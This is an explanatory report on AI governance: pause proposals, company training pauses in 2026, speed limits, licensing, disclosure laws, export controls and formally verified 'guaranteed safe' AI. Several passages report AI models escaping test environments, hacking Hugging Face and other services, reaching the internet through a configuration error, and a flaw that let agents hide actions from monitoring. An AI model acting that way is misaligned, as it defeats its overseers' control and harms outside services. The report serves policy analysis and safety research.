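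Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out that the signatories had not defined "power" or explained how anyone would verify a halt. Defining power is hard because nobody can measure a model that doesn't exist yet. In May 2023, seven weeks after the date on the letter, Google announced that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. Google couldn't know whether Gemini was more powerful than GPT-4 until it tested the model, so it could have joined the pause and kept training in good faith. A limit on training compute would have avoided this problem if OpenAI had published how much compute it used to train GPT-4.

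A halt is also hard to see from outside, because the company's data centres stay busy serving customers with the same chips. An inspector would need records of what the chips were doing. Shavit designed his inspection scheme to supply these, but in 2023 it was still only a proposal.

The signatories also left open what would end the pause. Laboratories and outside experts were to spend the six months writing safety protocols, but the letter gave nobody the job of declaring the protocols finished and made no provision for what would happen if none were ready in time. A footnote lists human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics and gain-of-function research as technologies that society had already paused. The most instructive of these precedents is gain-of-function research, which can make a germ more infectious or deadly. The US government stopped funding some of this research in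 October 2014 and lifted the halt in December 2017, once the health department had adopted a procedure for reviewing proposals. A specific event ended that pause, and the government could enforce it because it paid for the research. Private investors pay for frontier AI, so no government could stop it by withholding grants.

Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who runs Landing AI, called the moratorium "a terrible idea". He saw valuable new uses of AI in education, health care and food. He also thought that only governments could realistically enforce a moratorium, and he opposed their doing so because it would be anti-competitive and set a terrible precedent. The signatories, however, were willing to have governments step in.

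His complaint about competition does not fit this proposal well. GPT-4 was the leading model, so a cap at its level would mainly have stopped OpenAI and given its rivals six months to catch up. Elon Musk, one of the signatories, announced a rival company, xAI, that July, which gave critics a reason to doubt his motives.

Other critics rejected the letter's premise. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said the harms were about concentrated power, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the information ecosystem and the environment, and had never been about "too powerful" AI. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought the letter would feed the hype around AI and help the companies it was supposed to regulate. He worried more about existing models making harmful mistakes once developers connected them to the internet. Connected systems did cause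 the damage in the incidents of 2026, as he had expected, but more through their skill at breaking into computers than through mistakes.

No laboratory publicly joined the pause. By September 2023 more than 30,000 people had signed the letter, and Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that "the steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now".

### Partial pauses in 2026

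Companies first stopped significant training work after a security incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They also got into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs and tests continued.

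OpenAI paused training again in September, when a model in training used a configuration error to get onto the internet and reach another company's chatbot. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own research systems. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected those systems to the outside, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Some let agents escape their test environments and move between systems. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and decided to train its frontier models without internet access until it had adequate safeguards.

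Anthropic's delay was different because no incident prompted it. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that the company had postponed pre-training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. It had also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

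| Pause | What stopped | Duration | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | OpenAI had strengthened its research systems and monitoring |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | OpenAI had fixed the flaws and cut off internet access |
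| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of the next frontier model | At least six weeks | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on security |

These pauses were much narrower than the one proposed in 2023. Each company decided for itself what to stop and when to restart, and neither pause bound a competitor. *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, notes that both companies kept releasing frontier models during the autumn. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, when it had been due to begin training their successor. It also continued smaller-scale research during the delay, and UA.News says this research will make up some of the lost time.

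Outsiders had little chance to check. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, but the company announced this only on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, had published results from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. One flaw they found could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

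Even so, the pauses show that a company can stop expensive training for a stated reason, repair something and continue, which no one managed in 2023. They also suggest that a pause is most useful when the developer has a specific list of work to do. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September produced specific repairs, while six months of writing unspecified protocols might have produced much less.

### Asking for the means to slow down

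The largest appeal of 2026 was more cautious than the 2023 letter. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and speed it up until nobody could understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing development, but did not ask for a pause. They said that the world lacked these tools and that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. In effect, they conceded the main weakness of the 2023 letter, that nobody could verify a halt.

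On 12 September Amodei called for a slower pace in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed the idea within nine hours. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies with access like an employee's, having democratic governments and industry govern the pace together, and seeking coordination with China while keeping export controls. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators.

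Amodei still opposes a full pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not get powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the first argument applies only to a pause that excludes China. He wanted Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. If so, the dispute is about verification and diplomacy. Otherwise, Amodei's opposition depends on his confidence that companies can build such systems safely, which Mowshowitz thinks he hasn't adequately justified.

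Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further than a pause. They have a bill to ban superintelligent AI outright, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A ban would need an even clearer definition of "too powerful" than a pause does, because it would have no end date at which to correct a poor definition.

In November, Pachocki proposed that leading laboratories should agree on a level of perplexity and not go past it until their safety monitoring has caught up, according to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), which relies on a TechCrunch report. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If a model typically gives the correct next token a 25% chance, its perplexity is 1/0.25, or 4. A perfect predictor would score 1, the lowest possible value. The figures reported for OpenAI's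 models (about 0.91 for GPT-4 and under 0.8 for the newest) are below 1, so they must use some related scale.

This is a better measure than "more powerful than GPT-4". Prediction improves fairly smoothly as developers add compute, so a company can forecast a model's score before training it. The measure also stays useful as models improve, whereas a set of test questions stops being useful once models answer nearly all of them correctly. But Pachocki accepts that perplexity doesn't track the tasks people care about, and better reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its score. He didn't say what the first threshold should be. Laboratories would also have to measure perplexity on the same text and trust each other's results, which probably means outside audits.

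In his November essay, Amodei proposes a different kind of speed limit, aimed at full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own capabilities without human involvement. A developer would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve later models. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports a suggested wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily started with 14 days.

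The effect of a waiting period depends on how fast the cycle would otherwise run. If AI systems could produce a successor in 30 days, a company with no waiting period could go through about 12 generations in a year. A 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle to 44 days and allow about eight generations, while a 90-day wait would allow about three. The company could keep working with its previous model during the wait, so the limit would slow the compounding without stopping research. It would be hard to enforce, because the forbidden use takes place inside the company, where only an embedded evaluator or an employee would see it.

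### How a licence would work

Unlike a pause, which applies to everyone for a limited time, a licence applies to one applicant at a time and has no end date. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI projects above a certain scale of capability and be able to revoke licences. He also recommended independent audits and safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. Anderljung and colleagues cite an April 2023 survey in which 70% of Americans supported government approval before release, compared with 52% in a differently worded poll in January 2022.

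The subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a one-page framework that September. They wanted an independent oversight body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. The body would be able to audit applicants, and its staff would be subject to conflict-of-interest rules. Congress did not enact the framework.

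*Frontier AI Regulation* describes the options in more detail. Put together, they give the following procedure:

1. Before a large training run, the developer applies for a development licence. The authority could license either the company or the particular project.
2. The model does not exist yet, so the evidence concerns the company. The authority could require strong protection against theft of the weights, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment of the planned run.
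3. After training, the developer applies for a licence to release the model widely. It now has to show that the model meets set safety standards, using tests for dangerous capabilities, tests of how reliably the model does what its developer intends, and the findings of outside experts.
4. The authority grants the licence, refuses it or attaches conditions, such as identity checks on customers.
5. The developer reports regularly while it holds the licence. Inspectors could demand information, visit the company's sites and order audits.
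6. If the developer no longer meets the standards, the authority can revoke the licence.

Drug companies need approval before they sell a medicine. Requirements for approval at the development stage are rarer, but Anderljung and colleagues found precedents. Experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government, screen their staff and accept inspections.

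They gave several reasons for licensing development as well as release. Thieves may steal a model before its release, companies use models internally long before they sell them, and some models may never go on sale at all. These concerns looked secondary in 2023 but look much more important after the Hugging Face attack. The models responsible were running in an internal test, so a rule that covered only public release would not have applied to them.

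Amodei's proposal of November 2026 takes account of this but reverses the default. Stanton (2026) sets out the main terms in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models. The government could then block a release, a training run or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

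| Proposal | Who is covered | Activities covered | Default if the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | Projects above a set scale of capability | Licensed "efforts", with no exact stage | The project may not go ahead |
| Blumenthal and Hawley, September 2023 | Sophisticated general-purpose models and high-risk uses | Development | The developer may not go ahead |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Frontier models | Wide release, and possibly development | The developer may not go ahead |
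| Amodei, November 2026 | Frontier models | Training, internal use and release | The developer may go ahead |

The default matters because tests for dangerous capabilities are often inconclusive. Under a licence requirement, the developer must show that a model is safe enough to release, whereas under a power to block, the government must show that it is dangerous enough to stop. The default also matters when decisions are slow. If an understaffed agency takes a year to decide, a licence requirement keeps the model off the market for that year, while under a power to block it is already in use.

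### Entrenchment and enforcement

Ng, Narayanan and others objected that licensing would protect the large companies that were asking for it. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying to capture the regulators. He warned that a few companies would end up controlling AI. Meta, which gave away its models' weights, had its own commercial reasons to oppose licensing, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

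The argument rests partly on fixed costs. If a licence costs $5 million a year in tests, lawyers and paperwork, a company with annual revenue of $20 billion spends 0.025% of it on the licence, while one with revenue of $10 million spends 50%. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, made this objection to Amodei's plan in 2026. He called the plan "regulatory capture" and said it could not work for the many small custom models that businesses use, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article.

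The obvious reply is to exempt small developers. A compute threshold already does this for companies that train only small models, and Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies for smaller companies above the threshold. Sacks's point about custom models is harder to answer. A hospital supplier that fine-tunes a frontier model uses little compute, but a law that adds its compute to the original developer's could treat the result as a new frontier model. Lawmakers can avoid this by counting only the compute the supplier adds, but a small amount of fine-tuning is enough to remove a model's refusals.

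Capture can also happen after the rules are in place. An agency without enough experts depends on the companies for information, and its officials may hope to work for them later. Anderljung and colleagues recommend a waiting period before former regulators can take jobs in the industry, rotating staff between roles, and involving a wide range of interest groups in rule-making. These measures help, but few people outside the leading companies have trained a frontier model, and the agency would have to compete with the companies' salaries to hire anyone who has.

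The companies' motives are hard to read from their statements. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Amodei called for a slowdown when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader has less to lose from a slower race than the companies behind it. But Amodei also wants any federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas, and says that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would have little reason to leave itself exposed to stricter state laws and lawsuits.

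Altman has changed his position more than once. In May 2025, two years after recommending licences, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". In November 2026 he and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories should have to prove their safeguards before their systems pass each new level of intelligence relative to humans. If the 2023 testimony was a plan to shut out competitors, OpenAI didn't pursue it consistently.

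Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor also argued in a June 2023 essay that licensing was neither feasible nor effective. The cost of training was falling, so more and more people could build a given model without asking permission. They thought governments should concentrate on defending the likely targets of misuse. They also feared that restricting development to a few companies would make society more vulnerable to those companies' mistakes.

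They were right that a licence can't keep a capability scarce for ever, but an agency could find most developers of the newest models by their chips. The licence would then give defenders time between the first dangerous model and its cheap imitations, and its value depends on whether they use that time. Foreign developers are a bigger problem, because an American licence does not bind a company in China. Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with export controls, a block on China's remote access to data centres, better protection of model weights, and action against distillation. Each of these measures can partly fail, so together they would slow foreign competitors without stopping them.

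### What governments adopted instead

American states chose to require disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, issue a report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Illinois later passed a law that also requires audits.

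None of these laws makes a developer wait for approval. A company can report honestly that a model is dangerous and still release it, as long as it follows the framework it wrote and published. Mowshowitz also doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He says Anthropic already keeps a separate compliance framework for California alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Disclosure still has some value, partly because employees gain a legal way to report a company that departs from its own statements.

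Amodei wrote in June 2026 that transparency laws and similar measures "are not enough". Anthropic then published a proposal, summarised in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, for federal law that goes beyond the Californian and New York requirements. Developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a provision against "evaluator shopping", in which companies pick the most lenient auditor. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would limit that choice. The proposal also includes authority to block risky models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and make testing mandatory.

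On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The promise of an external auditor goes further than the commitments of July 2023, when companies promised tests but no outside check on whether they had carried them out. But the accord is legally unenforceable, so an auditor who finds a serious problem can't make the company fix it.

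The first embedded evaluators also have less power than their title suggests. Anthropic has begun working with them, and OpenAI has committed to doing the same. Mowshowitz credits both companies with letting evaluators in, but says they have not provided the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Without that access, an evaluator may miss the internal use that a speed limit on self-improvement would have to control.

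Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, there were still no new federal laws. Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, say that AI will be a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that they would try to regulate it but that the Trump administration would veto any bill they passed. Democrats would then need enough Republican votes to override the veto.

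### The export licence of June 2026

The US government has come closest to licensing a frontier model through export law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers.

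The restriction on foreigners cut off Americans too because it applied "inside or outside" the United States. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. A company that only had to block foreign countries could roughly filter customers by internet address, but under a rule about nationality, that filter would let through a German student in Boston and shut out an American working in Berlin. Asking for passports would not fully solve the problem, because export rules generally don't count permanent residents of the United States as foreign persons. Anthropic could have built a system to check each customer's status, but not immediately.

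The directive had the main effect of a licence requirement, since Anthropic needed permission to serve foreign users. But it came after the models were in use, and it named only one company's products. A designer of a licensing system would want developers to apply before release, and would want the same rule to cover every comparable model. The department could act quickly because it can tell a single exporter that it needs a licence without first writing a general rule. That speed would be useful in a real emergency, but this approach gives the company no published standard to meet in advance and its customers no warning.

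The legal basis was also open to question, because when a customer uses a hosted model, the weights stay on the company's servers and only text crosses the border. There is similar doubt about the legal basis for the department's November rule on renting chips.

In his November essay, Amodei supported giving the government the power to block models, but with "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". For a case like the one in June, the process would have to specify which models the rule covers, what evidence the government must produce, how long it has to decide on an application, and whether existing customers keep their access in the meantime.

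## Proposals for mathematically proven limits

A licensing authority would have to judge whether a developer's evidence of safety was good enough. In *Provably safe systems* (September 2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed replacing that judgement with mathematical proof. Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Omohundro works at Beneficial AI Research. Their proposal concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task, and they wanted "guardrails" precise enough for a machine to check. They argued that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible.

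In 2023, the strictest use of "guardrail" meant a mathematically proven limit. A proof covers every case, as long as its assumptions hold. Other guardrails are held to a lower standard, since a capability test can only sample what a model might do, and a filter that stops 95% of jailbreaks is still a good one.

### How a proof-carrying system works

The scheme has four steps:

1. People, with help from AI, write a formal specification, which states in mathematical language what a program must or must not do.
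2. An AI system writes the program together with a proof that it meets the specification. The result is "proof-carrying code", a term that the computer scientist George Necula introduced in the 1990s.
3. A much simpler program, the proof checker, confirms that each line of the proof follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule.
4. The hardware runs the program only if the proof passes.

Writing the specification takes care even for simple programs. The specification for a program that sorts a list of numbers might require only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and a checker would rightly accept a proof that it does. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the numbers in the input.

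The scheme doesn't require trusting the AI that wrote the program, because proofs are hard to find but easy to check. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, yet the checker for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, is only 300 lines of code. People instead have to trust that code and the hardware it runs on. Breaking a proof into parts makes the search much easier. If a proof is a string of 40 binary symbols, there are about 1.1 trillion candidates, but searching for each 20-symbol half separately reduces the total to about 2.1 million. Tegmark and Omohundro expected language models to become good at finding such divisions.

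Shavit's monitored chips would store evidence of a training run for inspectors to examine later. The hardware in this proposal would block the run unless its code came with a valid proof. DNA synthesis machines and drones would work the same way, so a terrorist who used AI to design a virus would face a separate barrier at each stage, from design to release. If sensors detected tampering, the device would erase its cryptographic keys. Governments would have to require all makers of sufficiently powerful hardware to build in these controls, and chips already in use would not be covered.

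Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that safety requires proof. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that holds in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since a computer has finitely many states, they reason, if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a capable attacker may find. But the theorem guarantees only that a proof exists. A memory of just 300 bits has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, too many for a proof to check one by one in practice.

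### A small verification by interval bounds

Tegmark and Omohundro accept that the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" for easy verification. A very small example shows part of the difficulty. Many neural networks alternate weighted sums with a simple function such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Take

f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(x − 0.5), with x between 0 and 1.

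Interval bounds are a standard way to verify such a function. The verifier ignores the exact value of x and tracks only the range in which each quantity must lie:

- 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(2x − 1) lies between 0 and 1.
- x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5.
- f is therefore at most 1 − 0 = 1 and at least 0 − 0.5 = −0.5.

This proves f ≤ 1 for infinitely many inputs, which testing could not do. But the true maximum is 0.5, because f is zero up to x = 0.5 and equals x − 0.5 after that. The bound is loose because it combines values that no single x gives: the largest value of the first term, which occurs at x = 1, and the smallest value of the second, which occurs only when x is 0.5 or less.

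Suppose the specification requires that f never exceed 0.6. The function meets this requirement, but the verifier can't prove it, so an engineer who relied on the verifier would reject a safe system. The method is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, but not complete, meaning that it can't prove everything that is true.

Dividing the range of x into one piece from 0 to 0.5 and five pieces of width 0.1 above that lowers the worst bound to exactly 0.6, so the proof succeeds. But the computation required rises steeply with the number of inputs. Ten pieces for each of 100 inputs make 10^100 combinations. A verifier that used the fact that 2x − 1 is always twice x − 0.5 would get the exact answer at once, but tracking such relationships across billions of weights also takes a lot of computation.

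Young reports in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified forms of a related problem, in which a system verifies the meaning of its own outputs, are NP-complete. No known method solves every case of such a problem quickly. This doesn't rule out proofs about systems designed to be easy to verify, so Tegmark and Omohundro expected the powerful systems people run to be mostly ordinary code. A neural network would discover a method, and AI would then translate it into code. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes what he calls a toy example. An automated tool turned a small network that had learned to add into a Python program, and the researchers proved the method correct for all numbers. Tegmark and Omohundro concede in their 2023 paper that a system able to convert all its knowledge into code this way might already have to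 be an AGI.

### World model, specification and verifier

A larger group, including Tegmark, Omohundro, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, relaxed the scheme the following year in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which requires three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a guarantee that the AI, or just its output, meets the specification according to the world model.

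Checking outputs avoids much of the problem with large networks, because a language model can remain a black box if a verifier examines each program or plan it produces before anyone uses it. The guarantee can also be probabilistic, such as at most a 1% chance that a machine overheats. The framework ranks verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. Strong guarantees need level 8 or above, and red-teaming by hand ranks near the bottom.

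The table gives three of the applications that Dalrymple and colleagues propose.

| Task | Specification | World model |
|---|---|---|
| Translate a program from C to Rust | Both versions behave identically; the new one has none of a stated list of security flaws | Permitted inputs; what an attacker can do |
| Drive a car | A ranked set of rules for driving, with a smaller core for the backup system | Other road users, the road, the weather |
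| Diagnose disease | Precise diagnosis; effective treatment | Human physiology and the patient's environment |

Each row is harder to formalise than the one above it. For many programs, engineers can define exactly what counts as identical behaviour, but nobody has a complete mathematical description of the human body.

### What a proof leaves out

Harm has no agreed formal definition. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute for harm can fail once a capable system optimises for it. For instance, a system instructed to reduce reported injuries could do so by discouraging people from reporting them.

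They reply that many useful specifications don't mention harm. For example, a formal specification can state that nobody may log in to a computer without valid credentials, or that a DNA synthesiser must not make any pathogen on a list. They also say that other approaches to safety need formal objectives, which is true of the reward models used in refusal training. But a reward model can still be useful if it is only roughly correct, whereas a proof based on a rough specification loses the certainty that is its main attraction.

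The narrow specifications also protect some things much better than others. It is easier to prove that nobody can break into a program than that the program will never help someone break into another one, because the second proof would need a formal description of every system the program might affect. Similarly, a specification that lists known pathogens does not cover new ones.

Andrew Dickson's 2024 critique, which *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes and answers, focuses on the gap between the model and the world. Engineers formally verified on-board software for the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. They proved that the software was free of certain design errors, but not that the landing would succeed or that a transistor wouldn't fail. Dickson thinks the threats that matter most are too complex to model. Predicting what an unfamiliar virus would do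 to a person would require simulating a human body over years, but a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

One of the framework's co-authors replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. If it predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and the temperature does, proofs that rely on that limit hold. The guarantee can also account for uncertainty about the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001, that is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. This favours approving a system for short periods and then verifying it again. While the system runs, a monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a simpler backup system if they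 diverge.

The critics were not persuaded. In the discussion under the same article, one called it "risible" to claim that anyone could build models both sound and informative enough to be useful. In another comment, someone asked what a sound model of human psychology would look like. The interval example shows why this is a serious question. A model that allows a chatbot's user to react in any way is certainly sound, but under that model almost any answer could lead to harm, so the verifier would approve nothing. The backup system also helps a car, which can pull over, much more than a chatbot, because it can't undo the harm once someone has read a dangerous answer.

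Dickson also accused the framework's supporters of promising a failure rate of zero. Martínez Suñé, who now works on the British programme that funds this research, objected that the 2024 framework requires risk to be quantified, not eliminated. He is right about the 2024 framework, but Dickson's complaint fits the 2023 paper, which promises an AGI that provably "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons". In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supports formal verification as one part of safety research, but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

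### AI-written proofs and the British programme

AI has become much better at writing proofs, the step that once seemed to require the most work. Tegmark and Omohundro reported that in 2022 a system from Meta could prove 82.6% of Metamath's theorems. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. DeepSeek's prover of April 2025 solved fewer than 50 of about 650 problems from the Putnam, a hard competition for undergraduates. In December of that year, ByteDance reported solving 88% of a similar set.

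Proving software correct has taken a lot of labour. The best-known example is seL4, the small core of an operating system, which has about 8,700 lines of C code and took roughly 20 person-years to prove. In a programme run by DARPA, the American military research agency, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by red teams, including on a helicopter. If AI can write such proofs with little human labour, engineers could protect far more of the software that AI-assisted attackers now threaten.

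The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding research to test this approach. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme that began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the framework's lead author. Ammann writes there that the programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper". The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine British teams were to work on applications.

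The programme has since changed direction twice. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a plan to train specialised AI, because Dalrymple expected ordinary frontier models to acquire the necessary skills. It moved £18 million from that work to open-source tools for writing and checking proofs. It later dropped a planned funding round for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, where eight projects now share £22 million. Their targets include software that contains AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. ARIA presents the projects as a test of whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade systems, which is still an open question.

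Cheaper proofs largely answer the objection about cost, at least where engineers can state what they want. Proofs also make it harder for an AI system to cheat. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) points out that a system can write code that passes a set of tests without being correct, while a proof has to cover every case. But even a very good prover can't make up for a careless specification. If a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must then examine carefully.

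Large networks also remain hard to verify. Ammann accepts that it may not be possible to prove directly that a network can keep a power grid stable. She hopes to train a second network to produce a certificate, a compact mathematical object that implies stability and is much easier to check than to find. This may work for a grid, since engineers understand its physics, but it doesn't provide a model of human behaviour.

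Cybersecurity suits the method because the world to be modelled is mostly other software. The model can still differ from the real system, however, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Buyers also need a way to know that a proof describes their actual machine, which Ammann lists among the programme's open problems.

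She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than it was in 2024. ARIA began the application work on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and it now says that progress at the frontier has disproved that hypothesis.

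## The objection that openly available models defeat controls

Filters, licences and verifying gatekeepers all depend on someone being able to hold a model back or watch how people use it. Since 2023 critics have objected that nobody can do either once a capable model is free to download. The argument runs as follows:

1. Models comparable to the leading closed ones are publicly available, or soon will be.
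2. The developer of a public model has no control over the copies that other people run.
3. Nobody can recall those copies.
4. Therefore rules on developers do not bind the people whom lawmakers want to stop.

The conclusion also depends on assuming that rules on developers work only by controlling models already in use, and that lawmakers are trying to stop only outsiders who would misuse a model, not the developer itself.

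### From the LLaMA leak to Llama 2

The argument became popular because of LLaMA, a family of Meta models with up to 65 billion weights. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (24 February 2023) presented it as a way for researchers without large computing facilities to study such models. Meta sent the weights to approved applicants instead of running the model for them. About a week after the announcement, a user of the forum 4chan posted the weights as a torrent, which let people download them from one another's computers. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

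Meta (2023) tried to contain the leak by sending the software-sharing site GitHub a copyright notice on 20 March. It asked GitHub to remove a project that it said hosted LLaMA or helped people download it. GitHub applied the request to the project and all its offshoots, 403 in total. But this affected only one website, and LLaMA was also shared by torrent, which has no central copy to delete.

"Leak" may be a generous word for how Meta's LLaMA model spread. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak* cites online comments that Meta had granted access without asking applicants much. Two U.S. senators (2023) wrote to Meta that it should have expected the model to spread. Meta said it would continue its open research practices, according to Fortune (2023).

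In May the security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Jim Waldo (2023) observed in *Big Tech Isn't Prepared for A.I.'s Next Chapter* that people could customise an existing model on a mid-priced laptop in a few hours, and no longer needed millions of dollars and tens of thousands of machines. With so many people in so many countries doing this, they argued, governments could no longer dictate what research and development took place. Governments could still regulate use, though "only for those who pay attention to the law", or encourage useful work with prizes and similar incentives.

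People who raised this objection were right about customisation, but the hobbyists they described were adapting a model that Meta had paid to train. Very few companies could train a new leading model from scratch, and a government could still find and regulate them.

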